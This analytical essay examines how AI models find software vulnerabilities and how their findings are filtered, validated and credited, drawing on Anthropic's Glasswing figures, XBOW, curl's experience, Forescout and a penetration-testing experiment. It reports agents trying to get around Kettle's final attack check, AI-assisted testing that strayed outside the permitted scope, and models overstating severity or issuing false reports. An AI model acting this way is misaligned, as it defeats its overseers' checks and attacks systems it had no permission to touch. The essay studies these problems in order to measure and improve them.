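| Read by the model | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged by the model | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (1.8%) are real. Files without flaws are so common that wrongly flagging a small share of them produces far more false alarms than real ones, so someone has to examine about 56 alarms for each flaw.

The model has still helped, because without it a reader would have had to search 1,000 files for each flaw. Picking one file out of 1,000 takes about ten bits of information, by the same measure used for hints. The model supplies about four of those bits, and whoever picks the real flaw out of 56 alarms supplies about six. If the operator publishes only the 90 real flaws, the model will appear never to be wrong.

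Real tools can be nearly this noisy. Google Cloud reports that naive AI code scanning yields true-positive rates under 7%. When Fort tested models on the repaired FreeBSD function, most still flagged it as flawed.

The term "false-positive rate" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. Statisticians use it for the share of files without vulnerabilities that the model flags, which is 5% here. Security companies usually use it for the share of alarms that are false, which is 98% for the same model.

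A machine can do much of this sorting. Suppose the harness requires the model to supply an input that triggers each suspected memory error, and a crash detector confirms the result. If the model succeeds for two thirds of the real flaws, 60 candidates remain, all of them real. The other 30 flaws are lost, but nobody has to read 5,085 reports.

A second model can also help. If it accepts 90% of the real candidates and 5% of the false ones, it leaves 81 real flaws among 331 candidates, or 24%. A third check of the same quality raises the share of real flaws to 85%. But this works only if the checks make different mistakes, and a model that has misread a function once may well misread it again. Cloudflare therefore recommends finding flaws with one model and validating them with an entirely different one.

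### Four filters

A candidate may pass through four filters before it becomes a published vulnerability.

| Filter | What it can establish | Help or measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical confirmation | The error occurs when the program runs | Helps the model, as part of the automated system |
| Another model | The report survives a second reading | Helps the model, as part of the automated system |
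| The operator's staff | An expert believes the flaw is real | Measures if the operator counts the rejects, helps if not |
| The maintainer | The flaw matters in this software | Measures whatever the operator sent |

The first two filters can run without a person, so they don't make a discovery less autonomous. But they do mean that some of the credit belongs to the system rather than the model. Carlini and colleagues write that they had not yet seen a false positive in the video library FFmpeg, and they attribute this to the crash detector.

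XBOW built a similar check for web applications. To confirm that an attacker could run a script on someone else's page, an automated browser visits the page and checks whether the script runs. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes XBOW's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who hoped he had given his audience good reasons "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability".

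The networking company Cisco wrote that models' claims are "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless", according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. Making the models state claims in a form they could check, and then check them, worked better than telling them to be more careful.

The staff's role is the hardest to classify. They are measuring the system if they record a verdict on every candidate, but if they quietly discard the failures, they are supplying the missing six bits of information. AISLE's reviewers supplied them when they picked real bugs out of nano-analyzer's top 30 to 40 candidates.

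Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* describes a harness at Google's security firm Mandiant that filters findings in stages. Several agents assess each suspected flaw, and another agent combines their verdicts. Consultants then try to reproduce every finding the agents confirmed and discard those they can't reproduce. In one investigation, this process produced more than 100 verified, serious flaws in two days. The harness produced tens of thousands of findings over ten months, but the article does not report what share of them the consultants rejected.

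Maintainers normally judge the results, but they can only judge what they receive. If an operator sends an unfiltered list, the maintainers have to sort it, so they contribute to the discovery as well as grading it.

### Anthropic's validation figures

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is a progress report on the program that uses Mythos Preview to secure important software. It states that by May 22, 2026, the model had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, with a little help from Anthropic's staff, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. According to the report, 1,587 of these (90.6%) were real.

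This check is a measurement, because Anthropic counted the 165 failures. But flyingpenguin (2026) objects that the 90.6% applies only to the checked candidates, and that for the rest the model is assessing its own output. In principle, the share of the 23,019 candidates that are real could be anywhere from 7%, if all the unassessed ones were false, to 99%, if all of them were real.

The security company Echo adds that the reviewed findings were probably not a random sample, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Anthropic sent the most serious findings to reviewers first, so the sample was not random in severity.

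Later figures reduce this worry. Anthropic listed 37,966 candidates as of November 2 (*About this dashboard*, 2026). Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. If the firms had simply received the best candidates first, the confirmation rate should have fallen as they reviewed more, but it rose. Better models or better automated filters could also explain the rise, and the firms had yet to review about five in six candidates.

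Maintainers may also disagree with the firms. Nearly five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones in Anthropic's public ledger. He questions the company's true-positive rate, then 91.4%, because more findings had been withdrawn or marked as duplicates than fixed. That is probably too harsh, since 2,096 reports were still waiting for a fix. The withdrawals made up 9% of the ledger's 2,736 entries, which is roughly consistent with a 91% rate, though more findings may be withdrawn later.

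The model's severity ratings have held up less well. In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating on 89% of 198 reports, and were within one level on 98%. By May, the model had rated 1,587 real flaws as high or critical, but reviewers had confirmed only 1,094 of them (69%) as that severe. Garrity found that, where maintainers had also rated a finding, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

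These samples differ, so the decline is not a clear trend. But it makes sense that maintainers would disagree most, because severity depends on how people run the software. Help Net Security reports that the model rated a flaw in Temporal Server critical, while the maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential.

### XBOW and Palo Alto Networks

In 2025 XBOW became the first automated tester to top HackerOne's US ranking. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes all the tester's findings as "fully automated", but says the company's security team reviewed them before submission to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports, and the outcomes it lists for closed reports add up to 886.

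| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Accepted, mostly without a fix | 303 |
| Duplicate of another report | 208 |
| Informative only | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

Lbath and colleagues write that the companies judged 72% of the 886 to be genuine. The figures give 72% only if duplicates count as genuine. Counting them as failures gives 49%, just under the scale's cutoff of one half, and leaving them out gives 64%.

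Counting duplicates is reasonable for judging XBOW's ability, since a duplicate is usually a real flaw that somebody else reported first, but it is less reasonable for counting discoveries. Some of the "informative" reports may also have described real flaws, because many came from programs whose rules excluded the kind of flaw reported.

XBOW does not say how many findings its staff rejected before submission. If the open reports turn out like the closed ones, and duplicates count as genuine, about 770 of the 1,060 submitted reports were genuine. Staff would then have had to reject about 470 bad findings before fewer than half of the system's original findings were genuine. XBOW's automated checks make that many rejections less likely, but outsiders can't rule them out.

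Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, scanned more than 130 of its own products over a month with models from Anthropic and OpenAI and found 75 real vulnerabilities. The average false-positive rate was roughly 30%, according to Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026). If that average applies to the whole set, staff sorted about 107 candidates to find the 75 flaws, which is far less work than sorting 56 alarms for each flaw.

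The false-positive rate varied widely, falling as researchers gave the models more information about the software they were searching. Those researchers saved work for whoever checked the results. A low rate can therefore reflect earlier human help as well as a good model. The company also maintains the products it searched, so its staff's check and the maintainer's check were not independent.

### The curl reports

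The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have judged AI-assisted reports that went through very different amounts of filtering.

| Reports | Sorting before curl's team saw them | What the team concluded |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions, first half of 2025 | Often little | About 5% were vulnerabilities |
| Lists from two researchers' tools, autumn 2025 | Little for the largest lists | About 15% of 809 issues were confirmed and fixed |
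| All submissions, spring 2026 | Varied | 15–16% were vulnerabilities |
| Mythos scan, May 2026 | The candidates were rechecked against the code | 1 of 5 was a vulnerability, 1 an ordinary bug |
| Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | Findings came with inputs to reproduce them | 5 of 45 were vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs |

The first row includes reports written without AI. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), on his blog daniel.haxx.se, curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg estimated that about 20% of submissions were "AI slop", worthless reports written by a machine, though he suspected AI in others. The project received about two submissions a week, so 5% means two or three real vulnerabilities. Three or four people reviewed each report, often for half an hour and sometimes for up to three hours. With 20 reports for every real vulnerability, the team spent at least 30 person-hours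 per vulnerability.

The autumn lists came from Joshua Rogers, who used an AI code analyzer called ZeroPath, and from Stanislav Fort of AISLE. In a podcast interview with Bressers (2025), Rogers said that he first sorted the findings himself. After Rogers had sent about 15, Stenberg, a maintainer, asked for all the results and took over the triage because he understood the code much better.

According to *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), also on Stenberg's blog, the first list contained over 200 potential problems and led to about 50 fixes. Remarkably few were complete false positives, and many of the rest were too minor to bother with. Stenberg (2025), in his newsletter *Daniel's week*, gave the final tally as 809 issues. The maintainers therefore turned down nearly 700 issues, even though they praised the tools. Most of the fixes were for ordinary bugs, so the 15% can't be compared directly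 with the 5% for vulnerabilities.

By April 2026 the slop had stopped. In another post, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg says that almost every report now used AI and that the share of reports that were confirmed had returned to its 2024 level or risen above it. Reporters and their tools were together filtering their findings at least as well as reporters had before AI became common.

Someone with access to Mythos scanned curl on Stenberg's behalf and sent him a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes on daniel.haxx.se that the curl team spent hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives about limitations that curl's documentation already explains. Rechecking the code could not catch these mistakes, because the code did behave as the report described. The report also listed about 20 ordinary bugs, with barely any false positives.

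Chance is unlikely to explain the difference from Anthropic's 90.6%. If nine in ten findings were correct, a set of five would contain at most one correct finding only about once in 2,000 tries. Curl is an unusually difficult target, and earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes, but that mainly explains why the scan found so little, not why so few of its findings were correct.

The November scan suggests another reason why the outside firms' verdicts differ from curl's. They may disagree mostly over what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic's service reported 45 vulnerabilities and that the team accepted five (11%). But 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem in the code. Curl had also recently raised its threshold for calling a bug a vulnerability. Stenberg concludes that the reports are of high quality but apply that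 label far too readily.

### Who gets credit for a filtered list

Mayoral-Vilches argues that a later human check makes a discovery less autonomous. That depends partly on whether the claim of autonomy is about a single flaw or a whole list.

In the invented example, each of the 90 real flaws can fairly be called an autonomous discovery, because the model flagged it before anyone checked. But the model and the people who checked its findings share credit for producing a list of 90 real flaws and no false ones.

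Filtering thus affects claims about accuracy much more than claims that a model found a particular flaw. When a company claims that nearly all of its model's findings are real, the rejected candidates matter most. They matter little to a claim that the model found a certain flaw in OpenBSD, provided that the model's report explained the flaw.

The most useful figure is therefore the number of candidates that people rejected, and companies often leave it out.

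| Operator | Candidates before human review | Rejected by people |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to November 2026 | 37,966 | 367 of the 6,376 reviewed by outside firms |
| Palo Alto Networks | Not given | About 30% |
| Mandiant | Tens of thousands | Not given |
| XBOW | Not given | Not given |

A reader also needs to know how the operator chose which candidates to check, whether reviewers told the model about its mistakes while it was still searching, and why candidates were rejected, since a duplicate or a trivial bug shows something different from a flaw that does not exist.

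Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* criticizes Anthropic for asking readers to trust its figures without releasing the details. Anthropic keeps a public ledger that gives details of individual findings once the disclosure deadline has passed. For the others, it gives a cryptographic fingerprint so that readers can later check that Anthropic hasn't altered them. But the ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so it omits most of what the reviewers threw out.

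Even the number of rejections does not measure how much knowledge they required. Rogers immediately dismissed one tool's warning that an attacker could use Squid, a proxy server, to reach an outside address, because fetching outside addresses is a proxy's purpose. By contrast, curl's own security team needed hours to assess the five Mythos findings.

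## How much skill the operator needs

The hours people spend on a search don't show how much skill it took. Someone can spend a day copying commands from a chat window without understanding them, while an expert can rescue a search with one remark, as Calif's staff may have done when they rejected two unworkable plans for attacking FreeBSD. A search that takes fewer hours may cost less, but if it needs an expert, fewer people could carry it out.

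### A reporter's first vulnerability

Greg Otto covers cybersecurity for the news site CyberScoop and has no coding experience. In October 2026 he found a serious flaw in WPIDE, a WordPress file manager and code editor that has more than 40,000 active installations. He writes in *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) that discovering, testing and reporting the flaw took six hours with two free AI models.

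Google's Gemini Flash 3.8 helped Otto choose a target. He didn't want abandoned software, because a flaw there wouldn't matter to anyone, or Linux, which thousands of researchers already examine. Gemini suggested something well maintained but complex, and recommended plugins that handle files. He chose WPIDE, installed it, opened its folder in a code editor and searched for a term the AI had given him. He didn't know what the term meant, and treated such words "like directions on a map".

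| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choose the target | Gemini suggested the kind of software, and Otto picked the plugin |
| Explain the code | The AI |
| Test the flaw | Otto, with the AI's help |
| Write the technical report | Otto, with the model GLM-5.3-Flash |
| Validate the flaw | Patchstack, which handles reports about WordPress plugins |

Otto did much of this by hand, so the AI had little autonomy. In the opening steps, the AI gave advice and he carried it out, which is A1 on the scale used by Lbath and colleagues. The discovery also involved little human expertise, because most of the technical knowledge came from the AI. A low autonomy level therefore doesn't mean that a skilled person helped the model.

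Otto knew more than a random member of the public. He had a basic grasp of the security industry and knew that attackers had exploited similar file-handling software on a large scale. He also took care not to break anything important. His knowledge helped him choose a sensible target and report the flaw properly, but it would not have helped him read the code.

The flaw was also a relatively narrow problem. Otto's technical report, *WPIDE ≤ 3.6.4* (2026), describes it as an incomplete fix for a flaw that had been public since July. The developers had added a security check that did not cover all of the plugin's pages. Anyone who knew about the July flaw had a strong lead, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when an old security fix led it to a flaw in GhostScript.

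Otto's tests included a negative control, a test in which the attack should fail. Patchstack validated the flaw 24 hours after he submitted it. These checks matter because a beginner can't easily tell a correct explanation from a convincing false one. Many of the people who sent worthless AI-written reports to curl in 2025 may have had about as much experience as Otto, but the maintainers had to find out that those reports were wrong.

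A low cost does not prove that the operator was a beginner. Kues (2026), in *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE*, reports a WordPress vulnerability that cost $25 to find with GPT-5.6, but Kues works for the security firm Searchlight Cyber. RCE, or remote code execution, means that an attacker can run their own code on someone else's machine.

### Engineers without security training

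Anthropic reports successes that took much less human work. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic engineers with "no formal security training" asked Claude Mythos Preview to find remote code execution flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

These engineers still had major advantages over ordinary beginners. They worked at an AI company, so they probably knew how to run a coding agent and set up a program for testing. They knew which kind of flaw to ask for. Their colleagues had a ready-made harness and extensive experience with memory errors, and the engineers could use a model that Anthropic had not released publicly.

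Checking a working exploit also takes less judgment than checking a written report. Someone who runs the exploit on a test machine can see whether it gives them control, even if they can't explain why. This makes the story plausible, but Carlini and colleagues give it only two sentences and don't say how many engineers tried or how many nights produced nothing.

### Forescout's simple prompts

In 2026, the security company Forescout tested whether inexperienced attackers could use AI to find and exploit flaws. Its researchers gave eight models, running as agents, simple prompts of the kind such attackers might write. All eight found the flaws in two short pieces of code. Four produced a working exploit in an easy exercise, and two of those, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, also solved a harder one.

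The results were much worse on real software. Forescout's researchers chose an old version of OpenNDS, which runs login pages for public Wi-Fi networks, because they had already found flaws in it by hand. They removed several of the more obvious flaws and asked each model five times to find a critical one that allowed remote code execution.

| Model | Found a qualifying flaw | False alarm | Reported nothing that qualified |
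|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5, each | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Only five of the 40 runs succeeded, and 28 ended in a false alarm. A beginner given one of those 33 reports at random would have had about a 15% chance that it described a real, qualifying flaw. Even with Opus 4.6, the beginner would have had to work out which two of five reports were wrong. Both wrong reports cited a genuine public vulnerability, which would have made them look more credible.

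One of Opus 4.6's correct reports described a previously unreported flaw that Forescout's own researchers had missed. A simple prompt was enough to find the flaw, but experts did the separate work of recognizing it as real.

Forescout concludes that Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 make these abilities accessible to inexperienced attackers. The evidence for Kimi is weak, since the model succeeded only on the exercises and raised a false alarm in every run on OpenNDS. No inexperienced people took part in the tests. Forescout's researchers imitated a beginner's prompts, but they set up the agents, prepared the target and judged the answers themselves. The tests therefore show that a good prompt is not always necessary, but not that a beginner could have done the rest of the work.

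In one exercise, a model may have done worse because nobody guided it during the run. Gemini 3 Pro failed the harder exploit task alone in 2026, although the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved it in 2025 with a researcher's guidance. Forescout saw the newer model get distracted by small mistakes in commands and abandon its plan. A person could have corrected those mistakes without knowing much about exploitation.

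Software can do some of the judging that a beginner can't. Forescout next ran RAPTOR, an open-source harness for security research, on the latest version of OpenNDS. RAPTOR produced 72 alerts and discarded 66 of them. Another agent, with access to a running copy of OpenNDS, rejected four more. The remaining two were real and new.

A beginner with this whole set-up would have received a short, accurate list. But RAPTOR relies on conventional code scanners, which couldn't follow data between OpenNDS's two programming languages, so it missed the new flaw that the simple prompt had found. After Forescout's researchers added rules and refined the prompts in their own version of the workflow, it found another flaw of that kind.

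### Researchers outside their specialty

Some operators have strong technical training in a neighboring field, which puts them between the beginner and the specialist. Anthropic's attack on HAWK is the clearest example. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which computers use to check whom they are communicating with. The weakness was in HAWK's mathematics, so it was not a software vulnerability in the usual sense, but the operator's role was much the same.

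Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one researcher worked on the attack with Mythos Preview over a week. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the mathematical structures that HAWK is based on. The model's agents read the earlier research, worked on the mathematics and ran experiments. The researcher mostly managed the project, advising the model on how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for its checks.

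Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack halves HAWK's effective key strength, which experts had not managed to do in two years of review. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

The agents also did some of the supervising an expert might have done. One agent rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The finished attack runs in full on a computer, so the researcher could test it without being able to spot every mistake in the mathematics.

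Anthropic's other main result was harder to check. A researcher built a harness in which Mythos Preview looked for better attacks on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. At first the model responded that improvement was impossible. The researcher replied that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. In response, the model rewrote its own harness with an instruction to search for genuinely new ideas. The researcher then suggested a harder version of the problem and, over the next three days, sent three further substantive messages telling the model to stop looking for easy results and keep to its target. None of the researcher's messages contained cryptographic ideas.

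The model found the main idea three days later and refined it into an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. Anthropic's researchers, who were not cryptographers, then spent several hundred hours learning enough to validate the claim and writing the paper. Two people needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct.

The operator's short messages may have required more skill than they appear to. Someone without research experience might have believed the model when it reported that nothing was left to find, or accepted its suggestion to switch to another cipher. But checking the AES attack took far more expertise than requesting it. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because the researchers could run it.

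### What experts add

Companies that tested the newest models in spring 2026 mostly said that skilled operators got more from them. Axios reported that vendors consistently saw the best results when experienced researchers guided the work, validated the findings and separated exploitable flaws from noise. XBOW's Albert Ziegler said the models needed a human "whose skill and control can match the brain's power". These companies employ skilled researchers and sell their services or products built on their knowledge. None of the reports compared experts with beginners using the same model.

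James Kettle's field test gives much more detail. Kettle is director of research at PortSwigger, which makes tools for testing websites, and has spent four years studying HTTP desync attacks. In these attacks, two servers handling a website's traffic place the boundary between one visitor's request and another's at different points, which can let an attacker steal other visitors' data.

*Can AI do novel security research?* (Kettle, 2026) describes a system Kettle built to invent such attacks and test them on websites whose owners allowed it. The system split 138 technical specifications into about 15,000 short fragments and asked a model for new ideas based on each one, which produced 30,000 possible attacks. Testing confirmed roughly 700 vulnerable systems, according to PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026).

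Kettle could leave this process running, but he had based it on his own research method and repeatedly repaired it. When he first asked agents to turn the results into working attacks, even the best models made mistakes he associates with poorly trained beginners. The models treated normal server behavior as a vulnerability, and better instructions didn't help. He eventually used ordinary code, which the model could not change, for the final check of whether an attack had worked. After he blocked the agents' attempts to get around this check, the system produced no false positives.

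Kettle's expertise mattered most when something odd happened. In one case, a bug in his software garbled a request, and the garbled version made a website leak part of its memory. Kettle realized that the system was causing dangerous behavior but ignoring everything except desync attacks, so he added a detector for unusual responses. The detector found another oddity, which led him to extend it, and the extended version exposed a zero-day in Apache Traffic Server, a program that relays web traffic.

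Kettle then tried to automate this way of following up results. The models made small connections but struggled with larger ones that he could see, even with heavy prompting. They did propose the idea behind what he considers one of his most significant discoveries. Servers often use the same code to read requests and responses, so an attacker can send a request that exploits features meant only for responses. Kettle recognized the idea's importance and validated it. He writes that neither he nor the system would have made the discovery alone.

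He also tested how his own knowledge affected a model's ideas by asking leading models to invent a technique that he had devised but never published. A general question never worked, but a narrower question that ruled out one unhelpful answer worked 5% of the time. When he added a related trick as inspiration, the success rate fell to zero because the models focused on the wrong part of it. With the newer GPT-5.6, the same inspiration raised the success rate to 30%.

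Kettle calls humans a "massive power amplifier" for AI research systems. His record of individual discoveries supports this for one expert working on his best subject, but nobody with less experience ran the same system for comparison. Its automated checks might have let a beginner collect many of the 700 findings. A beginner would have had more trouble recognizing which techniques were new. Kettle warns that some of the model's early suggestions were old techniques obscure enough to look new to someone unfamiliar with the field.

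Kara Sprague, the chief executive of HackerOne, thinks the advantage humans still have is in understanding organizations. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, she gives the example of a refund process that someone could abuse. A tester can recognize the flaw only by knowing how the process should work. In HackerOne's 2026 survey of researchers, 72% named such flaws as their fastest-growing category, and 68% said AI had pushed them toward more complex bugs. HackerOne's business depends on human researchers, but these answers suggest that they are moving away from work that AI does well.

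The need for expertise gives little protection against attackers who already have it. Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks told Axios that attackers would not face the same learning curve as companies, because they are already experts in how to exploit software.

### Penetration testers with and without AI

Penetration testers attack an organization's systems with permission to show what a real attacker could do. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, surveyed 167 people with a median of three years' experience in penetration testing. Of these, 159 had used language models for it in the past year. Among those users, 87% said the models still needed some human intervention, and 75% said they substantially checked the output before relying on it.

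Even if AI could do all the technical work, 85% of the 167 respondents would want a human to stay involved. Their most common reason was to control risk, for example by keeping the AI away from systems it had no permission to attack. That reason is partly about responsibility, so the result doesn't show that they thought AI would always need an expert's technical help. The respondents also have an obvious interest in the answer, and almost all of them appeared to be in mainland China.

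The same team ran a controlled experiment with 40 testers. They paired people with similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair access to Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each tester had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network. The team also ran the agent once without a person. Experts checked the findings and scored them by severity.

| | Testers with AI | Testers without AI | AI alone |
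|---|---|---|---|
| People or runs | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI had both a higher score and more findings in 18 of the 20 pairs. Because AI access was assigned at random, differences in talent are unlikely to explain this. Yet the highest individual score came from an exceptional tester working without AI.

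The AI alone scored higher than the average tester who used it, but it never got past the outer part of the network. Thirteen of the 20 testers using it did, so judging by score alone would miss what the testers contributed. On its own, the AI kept working on one website, where it found many flaws that led no further into the network. One tester started on the same website, stopped when progress stalled, and sent the AI to another program that offered a way in.

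Yu and colleagues conclude that humans and AI together can get further than either alone. The comparison with humans alone is strong, but the comparison with AI alone depends on a single run. If the agent reached the internal network in 65% of its runs, the same rate as the assisted testers, a single run would still fail about one time in three.

The records show that the testers intervened 1,131 times, or about 57 times each. In nearly half of the interventions, they told the agent what to do next, and in only 40 did they correct an error. One agent reported that it had run out of options, but its operator told it to keep looking, and it later reached the internal network. Another operator accepted a similar report and stopped. Persistence may have mattered more than technical knowledge in these cases, as it did in Anthropic's work on AES.

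Experienced testers still made mistakes. Expert graders rejected about 26% of the candidate findings from testers with AI and 19% from testers without it. Testers with AI also made 505 attempts on systems outside the permitted scope, compared with eight by those without it.

### What a controlled study can isolate

Yu and colleagues measured how much AI helps people who can already do the job. Each group of 20 had only one person in the lowest of four experience categories, and that person had still worked on real projects. The experiment therefore can't show how much AI helps a beginner, or how much better an expert does than a beginner when both have AI. Participants also attacked a network rather than searching a program's code for new flaws.

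Answering those questions requires testing beginners and experts, both with and without AI, and running the AI alone repeatedly. N0 and N1 are the average results of beginners without and with AI, E0 and E1 are those of experts, and A is the result of AI alone.

| Comparison | What it measures | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| N1 − N0 | What AI adds for a beginner | Otto's success, but no average |
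| E1 − E0 | What AI adds for an expert | 39.2 points for Yu and colleagues' mostly experienced testers |
| E1 − N1 | What expertise adds when both have AI | Accounts by experts, with no matched beginners |
| N1 − A | What a beginner adds to the AI | No direct measurement |

Anecdotes can't fill in these averages because people mostly publish their successes. If 1,000 beginners each spent six hours searching and only 1% found a real flaw, ten of them could write a story like Otto's. Otto's case proves that a beginner can succeed, but the success rate could be 1% or 50%.

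An experiment also has to count failed attempts and give everyone the same target. In the published cases, the expert often has a better model, a larger budget and a harder target than the beginner, so comparing their results can't show what expertise contributed. Researchers studying access to AI can avoid this problem by assigning access at random. They can't randomly make someone an expert, but they can give beginners and experts the same model, harness and time.

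Two studies cited by Yu and colleagues suggest that, in related tasks, the benefit of AI depends on the user's expertise. Basque and colleagues found this in an experiment on reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. They also found that unreliable answers could cancel out the benefit. Tang and colleagues studied a live hacking competition and found that both security knowledge and skill at using language models affected how well people worked with AI.

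Hacking competitions leave out one of the hardest parts of real vulnerability discovery, judging whether a finding is real, because a contestant who solves a problem obtains a code that proves it. A study could test this judgment by asking participants to say which of their candidate vulnerabilities are real before anyone grades them. This would separate the skill of getting a model to report a flaw from the skill of telling whether the report is correct. Running the study with both a bare model and a harness that checks its own results would show how much of the operator's judgment software can replace.

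## Naming the finder and dividing the credit

A beginner who followed a chatbot's directions and an expert who spent months building a harness can receive the same public credit, consisting of a name and perhaps a model's name beside it. The customs for crediting finders differ between CVE records, vendors' advisories and news stories.

### What a CVE record can say

The CVE Program's record format allows credits for people, organizations and tools. Each credit can carry one of nine roles.

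| Role | What the person, organization or tool did |
|---|---|
| Finder | Identified the vulnerability |
| Reporter | Notified the vendor or the organization that issues the record |
| Analyst | Checked that the flaw is real, or how severe it is |
| Coordinator | Helped the different parties respond |
| Remediation developer | Prepared the fix |
| Remediation reviewer | Reviewed the fix |
| Remediation verifier | Tested the fix |
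| Tool | Helped someone discover the flaw |
| Sponsor | Supported the work |

The format has three separate roles for work on a fix but makes few distinctions within the search. Someone who chose the target, built the harness or supplied a hint has no separate role, so the record must either list that person as a finder or omit them. A model could be listed as a finder or a tool, and the format has no rule for deciding which.

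Both the credit and its role are optional. A single credit can run to 4,096 characters, enough for several paragraphs about who did what. FreeBSD's credit for CVE-2026-4747, "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic", is 40 characters long. It is unusually explicit about the model's part, but "Claude" could mean Opus 4.6 or the then unannounced Mythos Preview, and "Anthropic" could be listed as Carlini's employer or as Claude's maker.

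Some credits are lost before anyone can count them. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, collects credits for people who report flaws and displays them on its advisory pages once those people accept. But Syed (2026), in *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*, found that the credits are missing from the records that other programs read. GitHub is also one of six organizations to which Lbath and colleagues attribute two thirds of the growth in CVE records in 2026.

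GCVE, a separate scheme for identifying vulnerabilities, published a newer standard in June, *AI-Assisted Vulnerability Information Annotation* (2026). It labels records that someone created, enriched or analyzed with the help of AI. A flaw that a person found by hand could therefore carry the label if a model drafted its description.

### Who gets to be the subject of the sentence

Outside the catalog, credit often depends on how a writer words a sentence. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* uses three different wordings in one passage: Sean Heelan "used o3 to find" a flaw in the Linux kernel, Google's Big Sleep "found" one in SQLite, and OpenAI's security agent Aardvark "has been assigned 10 CVEs".

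The o3 and Big Sleep discoveries are both A3 on the scale used by Lbath and colleagues, because people prepared the search in each case. A reader would naturally conclude, however, that only o3 needed a person.

Companies often name themselves as the finder. Forescout writes "we discovered four new zero-day vulnerabilities" in OpenNDS, the login software it used to test simple prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 reported one of the four after Forescout's researchers had missed it. Forescout names its methods in the same sentence, and there is a reasonable case for crediting the company, since it ran the search, checked the result and can answer the maintainers' questions. The standard definition of a finder also excludes AI models.

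Calif divided the work by task when it described WeWorm, a demonstration attack that spreads between phones through WeChat calls. The software developer Simon Willison reproduces the statement in *51 posts tagged “ai-security-research”*. Calif writes that AI can already do most of the work, while its team "provided the judgment about what to target and how to test it safely". Readers learn much more from Calif's two sentences than from "AI-discovered" or "we discovered".

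### How many records name an AI

Lbath and colleagues counted 268 CVE records from 2025 that name an AI system as finder, and 2,290 from the first ten months of 2026. The 2026 records made up 2.4% to 2.8% of all CVE records in each quarter.

A record counts as naming an AI if its credit, or a list published by a laboratory or vendor, names either a system based on a language model or the operator of one. A record that credits only a company can therefore count.

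The figure is a lower bound on AI's part in discovery, because most records name no tool and only 43% of records from 2026 name any finder. If all 2,290 records name a finder, they make up about 6% of the records that do.

The published share is the product of two unknown numbers, the share of flaws that people find with AI and the fraction of those flaws whose credit mentions it. A result of 2.5% could mean that AI helps find 5% of flaws and half of those credits mention it, or that AI helps find 25% and one credit in ten mentions it. The count grew by a factor of 8.8 per year between July 2025 and September 2026, but part of that growth may come from people naming the model more often.

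Patrick Garrity (2026), a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, published a second count in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*. For the first half of the year, he counts 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery. He combined his own list of disclosures attributed to Anthropic with data from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which tracks flaws that people found with AI.

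Garrity doesn't explain what the Berkeley tracker accepts as evidence of AI's involvement, so "AI-assisted" could cover both an agent searching overnight and a researcher asking a chatbot to explain one function. The tracker's total also can't be compared directly with the 2,290, because a flaw can be AI-assisted even if its record names only a person.

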